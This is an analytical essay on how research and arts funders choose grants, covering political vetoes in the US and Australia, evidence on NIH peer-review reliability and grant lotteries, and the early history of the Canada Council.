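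Later that year Congress told the chair to ensure that judgments of artistic merit considered "general standards of decency and respect for the diverse beliefs and values" of the public. The four artists sued. The NEA settled their individual claims by paying them the refused grants, damages and legal fees, but the challenge to the decency clause went on to the Supreme Court.

In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Court upheld the clause by eight votes to one. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor read it as adding something for the NEA to consider, without forbidding any kind of art. She also wrote that the government has more freedom when it chooses what to fund than when it regulates speech, but she left open how the Court would rule if the NEA used its grants to penalise disfavoured viewpoints. She noted that only a handful of the roughly 100,000 grants the NEA had awarded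 through its panels had drawn formal complaints.

By then Congress had cut the NEA's budget for 1996 by 39 percent and ended most grants to individual artists. Even an independent panel could not restore a category of grant that Congress had abolished.

The next large dispute was over grants that panels had already approved. On 2 May 2025 President Trump proposed closing the NEA, and within hours the agency began emailing arts organisations that it was ending their grants or withdrawing grant offers. It cited new priorities, including the 250th anniversary of American independence and skills in artificial intelligence. The panels had judged those projects under the old criteria and had no role in the cancellations.

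The NEA had also asked applicants that February to certify that they would not promote "gender ideology". After artists sued, it dropped the requirement and said its chair would instead consider the issue when reviewing each application. In September 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled this review unconstitutional because it disfavoured a viewpoint, a situation close to the one O'Connor had left open.

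### Australia gives up most of a veto

Until 2024 the Australian minister had a similar final say over research, approving or refusing projects that the ARC's experts had recommended. In 2017 and 2018 the education minister, Simon Birmingham, refused 11 humanities grants worth about A$4.2 million. He did not announce the refusals, which became public at a Senate hearing in October 2018. Birmingham defended them by saying that most taxpayers would rather not spend A$223,000 on a study of art around the Strait of Gibraltar. On Christmas Eve 2021 another minister, Stuart Robert, refused six more projects, including one on school students' climate activism, saying they were poor value for money or contrary to the national interest.

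In 2023, a review led by Margaret Sheil, a former head of the Australian Research Council (ARC), recommended changing who approves grants, and Parliament passed a change in March 2024. Since July 2024, a new board has approved most grants. The minister still approves some programmes of national scale. The minister can also order the board to refuse or end a grant for reasons of security, defence or international relations, but must notify Parliament.

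The reform changed who gives final approval to grants but left the other powers largely unchanged. A future minister could still appoint board members who share Birmingham's view of the humanities, though this would be slower and more visible than rejecting individual grants.

The old veto had also been a poor way to pursue a national aim. Ministers refused seventeen projects over several years, a tiny number compared with the ARC's awards, and the refusals didn't produce any research on subjects they preferred. A minister who wants more work on batteries has to get someone to propose it, and refusing a project on Gibraltar doesn't lead anyone to do so.

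### The American order of August 2025

The United States moved in the opposite direction. On 7 August 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14332, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025), which changes several steps in how agencies award discretionary grants.

Before a competition opens, a senior political appointee or their delegate must approve the announcement. Before an award goes out, an appointee or delegate must discuss the application with the review panel or programme office and check that it fits the law, the agency's priorities and the national interest. Where applicable, the award must "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". Appointees then review awards every year. Agencies must also try to revise their grant terms so that they can end a grant "for convenience", for example because priorities have changed, even if the recipient is not at fault.

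The order keeps peer review, but only as advice. Peer review has always been advisory at NSF, as at most American agencies, so the wording alone changes little. The larger change is that appointees must use their own judgment and may not "routinely defer" to reviewers. Career officials usually followed the reviewers' ranking, but an appointee who follows it every time now risks breaking the order. At least one expert in the field must review each scientific grant, and that expert can be the agency's own programme officer.

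The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) summarised the change as a move from oversight by career experts and peer review to oversight by political appointees. Seger (2025), writing for a federation of biology societies in *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grants*, called it the latest attempt to subvert peer review.

Parts of the order are not ideological. It calls for announcements in plain language, fewer overlapping programmes, and grants to a wider range of recipients instead of "repeat players". It also directs agencies to value reproducible work above an institution's prestige. Many scientists would welcome these changes, and career staff could make them without a political appointee reviewing each grant.

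On 29 May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a rule of more than 400 pages to carry out the order across the government. The rule would give appointees approval power and limit federal funding for publication fees and international collaboration, according to van Deelen.

### What courts, agencies and Congress have done

The main court ruling so far concerns earlier orders, from the first days of Trump's second term. Agencies carried them out by searching grant applications for words such as "diversity" and "climate change" and cancelling awards. Researchers' lawyers say the NSF grants caught this way included "Effects of Leaf Diversity on Aquatic Insect Colonizer Diversity", CalMatters reported in *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to impose DEI policies* (2026).

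University of California researchers sued the Trump administration over ended research grants and won an injunction. The appeals court accepted that a government may choose which programmes to fund, but objected that the administration had ended individual grants in existing programmes because of the viewpoint it perceived in them, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so courts elsewhere do not have to follow the appeals court's ruling, though lawyers in similar cases can cite it. In September 2026, another group of researchers sued the National Institutes of Health (NIH) over an alleged automatic screen for 235 disfavoured terms, as reported in Truthout's *Don't Be Fooled*, an opinion piece hostile to the administration.

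Government records also suggest that the White House chose particular grants to end. In May 2025 a member of the administration's cost-cutting team wrote that the White House had just sent him a list of grants on misinformation "that should be terminated" at NSF (FedScoop, *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations*). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told Congress that the White House was not involved in deciding which proposals NSF funded. A spokesperson later said Kratsios had been speaking only for his own office.

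Agencies have responded differently to the proposed rule. In early November 2026, more than 100 organisations complained to Congress that NSF and the Education Department had proposed rules that mirrored it, and that four other departments and agencies were adopting parts of it (*Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*, Inside Higher Ed, 2026). Less than two weeks later, NSF dropped its version, including changes that would have made grants easier to cancel (Knott, *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules*, 2026).

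Congress has only delayed the wider rule. A stopgap funding law passed in September bars the budget office from finalising it, or anything substantially similar, through 11 December 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). By then the rules from the budget office and NSF had drawn more than half a million comments, according to Education Week's *The Future of Education Research* (2026).

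The same month, the White House drafted another order, which would have set up an outside committee to veto NIH grants. The committee would have included the president's budget director and would have had to approve grants unanimously, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's New Power Grab Revealed*, which relayed reporting by other newspapers. One objector could therefore have stopped any grant. The White House dropped the plan after leading Senate appropriators objected (Roll Call, *White House drops executive order for tighter NIH purview*, 2026). Lim, Everett and Talcott thought it could return in another form (*Trump administration backing off NIH grant order amid pushback*, 2026). Senators of both parties have since discussed protecting merit-based grants in the next spending laws, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026).

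The effects on research are harder to measure because several policies changed at once. NIH awards ran about 44 days late on average in 2025, and the agency made 24 percent fewer new grants that fiscal year, according to The Wesleyan Argus' *Trump Administration Continues to Delay "DEI" Research Grants, STEM Professors Talk Impacts* (2026). But NIH had also started paying for all the years of a grant up front, which leaves less money for new projects in the first year, so the fall in new grants can't be blamed on political review alone.

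There is better evidence that officials are changing projects. The monitoring group Grant Witness found altered titles, abstracts or public health statements in 0.4 percent of renewed NIH grants in 2023 and 8.6 percent in 2025, according to UA.News' *US scientist removes cash payments from HIV study*, which summarised a Guardian report. Some of these changes went beyond wording. A researcher in Chicago had a grant to test whether $500 a month would help young people on low incomes keep up their HIV treatment. NIH staff asked her to remove the cash, and she replaced it with food and transport vouchers. NIH says experts evaluated all the revised grants. But vouchers may work differently from cash, so the new trial can't answer the original question.

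### The case for political control and the case against

The best argument for the order is that voters can remove a president but not a referee. The order presents this as a matter of trust, since the government holds tax revenue on behalf of the American people. Truman objected to the 1947 science bill on similar grounds. Hillman-Chartrand and McCaughey observed that an arm's-length arts council lets politicians avoid responsibility for failure. A taxpayer who dislikes the results then has nobody to vote against. According to MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026), Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office, has said that one aim of the new rules is to make clear who gives final approval.

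Peer reviewers can also share blind spots. The order states that outside researchers can't reproduce many federally funded results, and that applicants who can afford expert help have an advantage.

The order is much less convincing about the remedy. It doesn't explain why a political appointee would be better than a specialist at spotting a result that won't replicate. It also cites an unnamed study that put more than a quarter of new NSF grants in 2024 under diversity and other "far-left initiatives". That figure depends heavily on how the study sorted the grants, and the example of the insects on leaves shows how badly a keyword search can sort them.

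Critics also worry that an appointee could reject an application to punish a university and claim that the application failed to advance the president's priorities, as the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities argues in *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026). Because the priorities are broad and the decision is a matter of judgment, an outsider would find the real motive very hard to prove, so the power would make officials less accountable.

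A study that follows patients for five years will outlast most political priorities, so a researcher who expects a cancellation may choose a shorter study or not apply. Elizabeth Odders-White, a former finance professor at Wisconsin, told the Education Department that researchers can hardly sustain a programme that is continually threatened with termination. Under the department's earlier practice, officials could cancel an active research project for poor performance or mismanaged money, but not solely because priorities had changed.

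The argument from elections therefore seems strong for budgets, appointments and published directions. These set the purpose of the research, which is a question for elected officials, and voters can see them. The argument is weaker for the signature on each award, because that choice depends on details that an appointee usually can't judge and the public never sees.

When a funder ignores general instructions, a president can replace its director or ask Congress to reserve money for the neglected task. Applicants would then know the rules before they wrote their proposals. Something similar happened in the 1950s, when NSF neglected its duty to evaluate other agencies' research. Defenders of the order could cite such neglect to justify a veto on single grants, but security is a better reason, because a minister might see intelligence reports about an applicant's foreign partners that referees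 in chemistry don't see.

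## What reviewers select, and what changes when they score national benefit

The case for letting experts decide individual grants depends on experts being good at choosing between proposals. Researchers have tested this mostly at NIH, the world's largest funder of medical research, because it has decades of records linking reviewers' scores to what the funded research produced.

### How scores become a funding line

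In the years most of these studies cover, NIH divided applications by topic among roughly 200 committees. Up to three members read each application closely and scored it. The committee rejected 40 to 50 percent of applications without discussion and discussed the rest, which every member then scored. NIH averaged these scores and converted the average to a percentile, which ranked the application against others the same committee had reviewed that year. Each NIH institute, such as the one for cancer, generally funded its applications in order of percentile, starting with the lowest, until its money ran out. The cut-off was seldom above the 20th percentile, and at some institutes it was nearer the 10th.

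A single reviewer can decide which applicants fall above a funding line like this. Suppose a small funder has money for two of four proposals, and three reviewers score each one from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent).

| Proposal | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.33 | Funded |
| B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.67 | Funded |
| C | 7 | 7 | 2 | 5.33 | Rejected |
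| D | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.33 | Rejected |

If the third reviewer had given C a 4, C would have averaged 6.00 and taken B's place. D would lose whatever score that reviewer gave C. The reviewer may have noticed a flaw that the other two missed, or may just dislike the method, but the average is the same either way.

### Whether better scores lead to better research

In 2015 two economists published the largest test of NIH's scores. They counted the papers, citations and patents that followed 137,215 research grants NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. They left out rejected applications because a grant helps anyone produce papers, so comparing funded and rejected applicants would have confused the reviewers' foresight with the effect of the money. They compared grants from the same committee and year, and adjusted for each applicant's earlier papers, earlier grants, experience and university, so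 reviewers got little credit for picking someone who was already successful.

Projects that reviewers scored about ten percentile points worse yielded 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer papers, and 19 percent fewer papers among the most-cited 1 percent in the world. Reviewers evidently learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from a CV. But their scores did not help weed out projects whose papers hardly anyone cited.

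A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They dropped every grant with a percentile worse than 20, because NIH by then rarely funded such applications, which left 102,740 grants. They then split these into a more-cited half and a less-cited half. If you draw one grant at random from each half, the more-cited one has the better score 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Percentiles explained about 1 percent of the variation in citations, and 17 percent of the grants with a perfect percentile of zero produced no citations. Only grants with a percentile of 2 or better clearly stood out from the rest.

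These results conflict less than they seem to. They differ partly because the economists included weaker applications, which are easier to tell apart from strong ones. The two analyses also measure different things. In Fang and colleagues' data, each extra percentile point went with 9.6 fewer citations on average, so ten points would correspond to about 96 fewer citations, when the median grant received about 128. That is a large average difference, but it is hard to see when comparing two individual grants because citations vary so much from one grant to the next.

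A funder that makes thousands of awards gains a fair amount from following the scores, even though an applicant who just missed the cut-off has good reason to think she was unlucky.

*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* interprets the two studies as showing that reviewers can recognise the top 2 percent of applications and the weak ones, but can distinguish little among those in between. It also raises the possibility that applicants' fame may attract both good scores and citations. The economists' adjustments make fame less likely to be the main explanation for the link between the two, though no dataset fully measures reputation.

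Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Past performance, peer review, and project selection*, did include rejected applicants, but looked at their records before they applied, not at what they did afterwards. The study covered 1,178 applications to the Dutch social science council, of which 275 succeeded. The council favoured people with above-average publication records over people with below-average ones, but within the above-average group a better record did not improve anyone's chances. The best rejected applicants also had stronger records than the funded group, although this comparison is a little unfair because it sets only the best of those rejected against everyone funded.

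### How far reviewers agree

Scores can't predict much if they depend on who gives them. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated NIH's process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement among reviewers on quality, and the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research.

Discussion produced agreement within panels but not between them. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (2017), Carnes and Pier report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels, so another panel discussing the same application was likely to reach a different consensus.

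*When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) argues that the zero agreement between reviewers mainly reflects which applications they saw. NIH had already funded all 25, so the applications came from roughly the top 18 percent. Reviewers who can easily tell good proposals from bad ones will still look inconsistent if they see only good ones. Some critics have nonetheless cited the zero as proof that peer review is arbitrary.

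Researchers usually measure reviewer agreement by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals rather than from differences between reviewers or chance. Using 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, Erosheva and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three, a level commonly called good. When they kept only the best two-thirds of the applications, the estimate fell to about zero.

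That is a good defence of peer review as a filter, but it doesn't help much with the final ranking, because a funder that can afford only the best tenth has to choose within the range where reviewers stop agreeing. Erosheva and colleagues think reviewers might do better if funders asked them to compare the leading proposals directly, instead of placing each on a scale meant for every application. The narrow range also can't fully explain the low agreement. In another experiment, 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH applications, half of which NIH had turned down, and agreement was still low.

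The best recent evidence comes from Norway. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four funders, using methods fixed in advance. A single reviewer's reliability ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across funders. Averaging over the usual number of reviewers raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65.

Adding reviewers makes the average score more reliable, but only slowly. If one reviewer has reliability *r*, the average of *n* reviewers has reliability *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). The Norwegian Cancer Society would need 8 reviewers per application to reach a reliability of 0.75, and the Foundation Dam, a health charity, would need 14. A reliability of 0.75 is a common threshold for "good" and is stricter than the standard that Erosheva and colleagues used.

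The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much reliability NSF lost when it cut its minimum from three reviews to two. An early study that Hesselberg and colleagues cite put the reliability of a single NSF reviewer between 0.17 and 0.37. The combined reliability would then be between 0.38 and 0.64 for three reviewers, and between 0.29 and 0.54 for two.

Only 3 percent of the variation in disagreement came from the stable habits of particular reviewers, so a funder could remove little of it by retraining or dropping the eccentric or harsh ones. Specialists whom the funders had picked for their knowledge of the topic disagreed more than general panel members, by about 15 percent of the average disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They now expect only small gains from clearer criteria and more structured forms.

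One exception is *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which reports very high agreement among reviewers of a European Union programme for researchers' training and mobility. But reviewers can agree closely without being reliable. If three reviewers give nearly every proposal a high mark, their scores will be close but useless for ranking. The study suggests that the high quality of the proposals may explain part of its result.

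Even a reliable panel makes many mistakes when money is short. If reviewers' scores measure quality and follow a normal distribution, with a reliability of 0.61, a funder that supports half its applicants will pick about 79 percent of the proposals that belong in the top half. One that supports a tenth will pick only about 54 percent of those that belong in the top tenth. A government can therefore improve selection by raising the budget or discouraging hopeless applications, even if reviewers become no more reliable.

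### Novel proposals

Random error hurts unlucky applicants, but a bias against new ideas could hold back whole subjects. In an experiment published in 2016, a leading American research university ran a real medical grant competition and randomly assigned proposals to reviewers, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, possibly because they could see more of the problems.

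The reviewers may have been right about some of the novel proposals, since new ideas often fail. The experiment tested how people score novelty but didn't track which projects succeeded. The 2015 analysis of NIH grants also gives some reason to doubt a strong bias against novelty, because reviewers' scores were most informative about the rarest successes. Grants scored ten percentile points worse produced 22 percent fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1 percent. But the analysis covered only funded grants, so it can't show whether reviewers rejected the strangest ideas altogether.

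Averaging scores adds to the problem. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point out that novel ideas are less likely to win consistently high ratings, so a funder that looks only at the average will tend to reject them. Proposal C in the table above, for example, lost to a proposal that nobody rated above 6, even though two of its three reviewers gave it the highest possible score. A funder that wants unusual work could set aside some grants for proposals that split the panel, though it would also fund more bad ideas that two reviewers happened to like.

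This matters for national aims because work on a neglected problem often looks novel to reviewers from established fields. A government could announce that it wants such work and still see little of it funded.

### Asking reviewers to score public benefit

Funders increasingly ask reviewers about public benefit as well as scientific merit. *Criteria for assessing grant applications* (Hug and Aeschbach, 2020) combines 12 studies of the reasons reviewers give for their judgments. Reviewers assessed a project's aims and outcomes by their originality, academic relevance and relevance outside academia. Eight of the 12 studies covered medicine and health, where it is easier to see who might benefit than in a field such as number theory.

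NSF has had a "broader impacts" criterion since 1997. Around 2009, British research councils introduced a separate statement called Pathways to Impact, in which applicants explained how they would help people outside academia use their research. UKRI dropped it in 2020 and asked applicants to cover impact in the main proposal. In 2011, Britain's engineering research council began asking reviewers to judge a project's "national importance" as a criterion secondary to quality.

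Whether such a criterion changes who wins depends on how the funder combines the scores. B beat C by a third of a point on merit. Suppose reviewers also score public benefit and give B a 5 and C a 6. If the funder averages the two criteria, B scores 5.33 and C scores 5.67, so C wins the grant. If public benefit is only a minimum standard and both proposals meet it, B still wins. And if reviewers give nearly everyone a 5 for public benefit, the criterion's weight makes no difference.

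NSF's rule is closer to a minimum standard. It sets no fixed weights, so a programme officer choosing between good proposals may favour one for its strong broader impacts or may ignore those impacts.

There is very little direct evidence on how often these criteria change the result. A proper test would have reviewers score the same applications with and without the criterion, but funders seldom do this. Research on panels has often avoided the question. Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff left out the Dutch council's thematic grants, which received €13 million of its annual €36 million, partly because criteria such as benefit to society were "more opaque". The Norwegian data include public benefit, since three of the four funders have scored excellence, impact and implementation since 2019, but Hesselberg and colleagues analysed an overall or combined score. Erosheva and colleagues note that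 reviewers agree no more, and sometimes less, on separate criteria such as originality than on a proposal as a whole. Scores for public benefit are probably at least as noisy.

Applicants can also adapt what they write. Academics in Britain and Australia have told interviewers that they exaggerated the impact claims in their grant applications, and some admitted more or less making them up. A panel of chemists would struggle to spot such claims, because they can tell whether a proposed catalyst is plausible but may not know whether a factory would switch to it.

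A national benefit criterion can still do some good without changing which proposals win. If applicants promise to train teachers or share data, and the funder checks that they do, the public gets something it would otherwise have missed. But this benefit is added to the research, and doesn't mean the funder has chosen more useful research.

### Separate judges for relevance and quality

Some funders have one group judge scientific merit and another judge how well proposals fit the funder's goals. The US Department of Defense runs medical research programmes on subjects that Congress names, such as breast cancer, and reviews proposals in two stages. The first panel rates the scientific merit of each proposal separately. A second panel then compares the well-rated proposals and recommends a set that suits the programme's goals. Both panels include scientists and patients or their advocates.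 NIH has a milder version, in which an advisory council that includes members of the public looks over the review committees' work with the institute's mission in mind.

This design lets people judge what they know about. It also lets the funder see whether a proposal failed on quality or on relevance, which a single combined score hides.

The order of the stages matters too. If the relevance panel goes first, scientists don't waste time on good proposals that the funder doesn't want. But the panel may throw out work whose use only a specialist would recognise, such as the seemingly unrelated research that Bush expected to help with heart disease. Reviewing quality first avoids some of this, because specialists can explain the connection in their reviews before anyone considers relevance.

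A funder can't easily tell whether a relevance panel selects for relevance. Panels differ so much that almost any second panel would change the list of winners, even one that judged merit again. So if different projects win after a funder adds a relevance panel, the funder has learned little. It would need to compare the relevance panel's choices with those of a second merit panel, then check years later which panel's projects people had used.

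### Drawing lots among near-equal proposals

If reviewers can't distinguish between the proposals near the cut-off, a funder could use a partial lottery. Reviewers remove the weak proposals and sometimes pick a few outstanding ones, and the funder draws the remaining winners at random. Fang and Casadevall argued for such a system at NIH in *Research Funding*.

Luck already affects which proposals win. Stafford's *Distributed Peer Review* describes a trial in which applicants reviewed one another's proposals. Their choices differed from those of a conventional panel, and a second run would very probably have produced different winners, simply because each proposal would have gone to different reviewers. However, Stafford also reports that two Dutch panels that saw the same proposals agreed more often than chance.

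Several funders have tried lotteries. New Zealand's Health Research Council uses one for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. In a survey of its applicants, 63 percent of the 126 who replied found the lottery acceptable for these grants and 25 percent did not. Only 40 percent supported using lotteries in other schemes. The views of applicants who didn't reply are unknown, so support among all applicants may be higher or lower.

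The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, began drawing lots for small grants of up to £10,000 in 2022. It reported a more diverse group of winners, by ethnicity and institution. But more people from under-represented groups may have applied once they knew about the lottery, so the draw itself may not have caused the change. The Swiss National Science Foundation estimates how uncertain each proposal's rank is and draws lots only among those too close to the funding line to separate.

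These trials suggest that lotteries are workable and that many applicants will tolerate them. They don't yet show whether lottery winners do research as good as applicants chosen by a panel do.

The NIH data allow a rough guess at how many citations a lottery would lose. Imagine a funder with enough money for half of the applications in the top 20 percentiles. Its grants will have an average percentile of about 5 if it follows the scores and about 10 if it draws lots. On the economists' estimate, that difference would mean around 8 percent fewer citations, and on Fang and colleagues' unadjusted figures it would mean about 48 fewer per grant. The loss is modest, but it suggests that a lottery among the whole top fifth goes further than the evidence supports. A draw limited to proposals very near the funding line, as in Switzerland, would lose far fewer citations.

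A lottery is also neutral about national aims, because it draws from whatever subjects are in the pool. Fang and colleagues mention an alternative that matters more for a government with goals, in which reviewers identify the top 20 percent of proposals and the funder chooses among those according to its priorities. If a drought project and a project on beetle wings score two points apart, a government that cares about drought gives up very little by picking the drought project.

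Someone has to make that choice, and the NIH data offer slight evidence that staff can do it well. About 1 percent of the funded grants had percentiles worse than 50, so officials must have made a special case for them. These grants earned more citations than expected from their scores. But officials rarely made such exceptions, and might do worse if they made them routinely.

Other proposals would remove the sharp cut-off or even the panel. *funding decision making systems* discusses paying each applicant a share of the requested sum that rises with the reviewers' ratings, so that a small difference in score produces only a small difference in money. An obvious drawback is that a half-funded clinical trial may produce nothing useful. Bollen, Crandall and colleagues (2013), in *Collective allocation of science funding*, simulated a system in which every scientist gets the same sum each year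 and must give half of all they receive to other scientists. They used citations to represent the gifts, and the resulting spread of funding was similar to that of NIH and NSF, although the amounts for individual scientists matched only loosely. The system has no built-in way to direct money towards public goals, but Bollen and colleagues suggest keeping ordinary grants alongside it for areas of national interest, or giving scientists in favoured disciplines a larger starting sum.

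### What a panel can be trusted to judge

Within a subject, a panel can remove weak proposals and recognise some of the very best, but its exact ranking of the rest is much less reliable. Funders should probably stop rejecting proposals over a gap of one or two percentile points.

Almost none of this evidence supports using panels to choose between subjects. NIH's percentiles ranked each application only against others the same committee had seen, so a 10 in immunology and a 10 in neuroscience did not mean the two projects were equally valuable. The economists also made their comparisons within committees. A panel drawn from both fields could score both projects on one scale, but, as Weinberg described, experts tend to favour their own field.

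It is less clear whether panels can tell useful work from work that is merely competent. In the NIH data, a percentile score ten points worse went with 14 percent fewer patents, including patents that other people took out after reading the grant's papers. NIH had asked reviewers to judge scientific merit, including significance, not to predict patents. The result is consistent with Bush's and Polanyi's views, since it suggests that judgments of scientific merit carry some information about practical value. But while patents cover drugs and devices, they miss benefits such as a safer hospital routine or the discovery that a common treatment doesn't work. The economists would have preferred to measure health and survival but found it too difficult.

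A funder with a national aim should therefore settle the subject before the panel meets and say openly how much public benefit will count. If usefulness depends on what nurses, engineers or farmers would do with the results, the funder should ask some of them.

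## A broad purpose without a plan: the Canadian and British arts councils

The founders of the Canadian and British arts councils gave each council a purpose, some money and a lot of freedom, and trusted it to find work worth funding. They decided little else before the first panels met. If a funder can serve a national aim without stated priorities or a plan, the arts are a likely place to find an example.

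### The Massey Commission

In 1949 the Canadian government set up the Royal Commission on National Development in the Arts, Letters and Sciences, usually called the Massey Commission after its chairman, Vincent Massey. According to the National Library of Canada, it held 114 public hearings and made 146 recommendations on subjects including broadcasting, museums and universities. In one chapter of its report, *A Council for the Arts, Letters, Humanities and Social Sciences* (1951), the commission proposed a new funder.

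Canada already had a National Research Council for the natural sciences, but nothing similar for the arts or the humanities. Outside a few large cities, people mostly heard music and drama on the radio. Performers couldn't afford to tour such a large country, so they lived precariously or went abroad.

Some witnesses wanted a culture ministry and others wanted the federal government to stay out of the arts. The commission rejected both. It found only one useful model abroad, the Arts Council of Great Britain, which spent Treasury money but made its own decisions.

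Artists' organisations asked for seats on the new council, and the commission refused. Artists could be members, but only as public-spirited citizens and not as anyone's delegates. This rule partly addressed Truman's objection to a board made up of likely grantees.

The commission gave the council a few definite jobs, such as running scholarships and acting as Canada's national commission for UNESCO, the United Nations cultural body. It deliberately left the rest open and expected the council to work out its policies through experience. It suggested underwriting tours and commissioning music for national events, but said these suggestions should not limit the council's freedom.

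### A hundred million dollars and no precedent

The Canadian government was at first not inclined to create the Canada Council, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Massey Commission*. It changed its mind after collecting a windfall in death duties from the estates of two Nova Scotia industrialists. In March 1957 Parliament created the council to promote the study, enjoyment and production of the arts, humanities and social sciences, and gave it $100 million.

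The first chairman, former defence minister Brooke Claxton, said in a speech that October, *One Hundred Million Dollars for What?* (Claxton, 1957), that considerably more than half the money would go to university education. Parliament had put $50 million into a fund for university buildings and divided it among the provinces by population. The Council then agreed with the universities to divide each province's share by student numbers. A fixed formula was probably wise, because Claxton was connected with Carleton University, which received one of the first three grants.

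The other $50 million was an endowment, and the Council could spend only the income, about $2.5 million a year. After running costs and UNESCO work, this left about $2.3 million for scholars and artists. Scholars were easier to fund than artists because the humanities and the social sciences each had a research council that could review applications. The Federation for the Humanities and Social Sciences' *1957* explains that these research councils had previously awarded their own grants and now advised the Canada Council instead.

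The arts had no such machinery. Claxton had to divide perhaps a million dollars between music, theatre, painting, writing and ballet, between organisations and individuals, and between established work and the avant-garde. He said he had no precedent, and that none of the major American foundations had a comprehensive arts programme because they found the subject too controversial and expensive. He expected that "a pattern will emerge more clearly" as the Council made awards.

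Claxton also said that a capital sum let the Council plan ahead, which a body funded by annual appropriations could not easily do. The Council therefore started with funding unusually well suited to a long-term plan, but it did not have one.

### From endowment to annual votes

The endowment soon became too small for what the Council wanted to do. Parliament gave the Council an unconditional $10 million in 1964–65. A grant of $16.9 million in 1967–68 increased its arts funding fivefold, according to the Canada Council's timeline. The *1973-74 Annual Report* lists the annual grant from Parliament as the Council's most important source of income. The arts budget reached $32.6 million in 1975–76. The endowment would have covered about 8 percent of that at its 1957 return of 5 percent.

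Annual votes allowed the Council to grow, but they also let governments restrict its funding. In 1979–80 the chairman, Mavor Moore, said that arts funding through the Council had not risen in real terms for five years and that support for new artists and companies was being seriously cut back. So when money was short, newcomers seem to have lost out to organisations that already had grants. Parliament first cut the Council's appropriation in 1985–86, and between 1987 and 1991 the real value of its grants fell by 30 percent.

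Ministers also gave the Council money for particular purposes. In 1987–88 the Department of Communications transferred $4.8 million to it for grants to publishers. A year earlier the Council had received $3 million to set up a commission that paid writers for the use of their books in libraries.

The government could change the Council's remit too. The Massey Commission had argued against a separate body for the humanities and social sciences, but in 1977–78 the government created one and left the Canada Council with only the arts. In the early 1990s the government tried to reunite the two bodies, but the Senate defeated the bill.

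The Council defended its choice of individual grants throughout. In 1976–77 its chairman, Gertrude Laing, told a parliamentary committee that it would continue to judge artists by the merit of their projects, not their political convictions. Under the *Canada Council for the Arts Act* (1985), the Council's staff are not part of the federal administration, except for their pensions, but the cabinet can dismiss the Council's director at any time.

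### Strategic plans

The Council published a strategic plan in 1995, after an eight-month review and consultations in 17 cities. Its priority was to support artists and arts organisations in creating, producing or distributing works of art, which covers almost everything an arts council might do. The plan was more specific about administrative costs, which the Council promised to cut by nearly half over three years. It met that target.

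The plan for 2016–21 gave more detail about the art. In *Shaping a Brighter Future*, Simon Brault, then the Council's head, describes four commitments: to support artistic excellence and a more diverse public, help artists use digital technology, renew the Council's relationship with Indigenous artists, and raise the profile of Canadian art abroad. The Council also replaced more than 140 programmes, most of them tied to a single art form, with six that were open to any discipline.

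The Canada Council's *Decision-making process* says that the current strategic plan guides how the Council divides its budget between programmes, so these stated priorities affect spending. But they don't amount to a plan with ordered steps. Nobody had to finish the digital work before the international work could begin, and there was no apparent reason to require it.

The federal government doubled the Council's budget soon after the 2015 election, but money has recently tightened again. In an open letter, *The Choices Shaping the Future of Canada's Arts Ecosystem*, the Council's present head, Chawla (2026), reports a permanent loss of nearly $10 million from 2026–27, at a time of near-record applications. She chose to put slightly more into multi-year support for organisations and into touring, and said many strong projects had gone unfunded.

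### What the Canada Council achieved

The Council certainly came to fund many more organisations. The figures below come from the Canada Council's timeline.

| Organisations with Council support | 1957–58 | 1991–92 |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestras | 9 | 33 |
| Theatre companies and groups | 3 | 197 |
| Dance companies | 3 | 35 |
| Periodicals | 2 | about 100 |

Support for writing grew in the same way. In 1959–60 eight poets, including Leonard Cohen, received $25 each for readings. By 1990–91 the Council was helping organise nearly 2,000 readings a year. It started block grants for publishers in 1972–73 and three years later was assisting 149 of them in 38 communities.

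Brault thinks the Council played a key role in the country's cultural evolution, and he calls the Canadian arts of the 1950s barren. He may be right about the role, but he was running the Council when he wrote this, and the table doesn't prove it. The table counts groups that received grants, so a theatre that existed in 1957 without a grant and got one in 1970 would look like growth.

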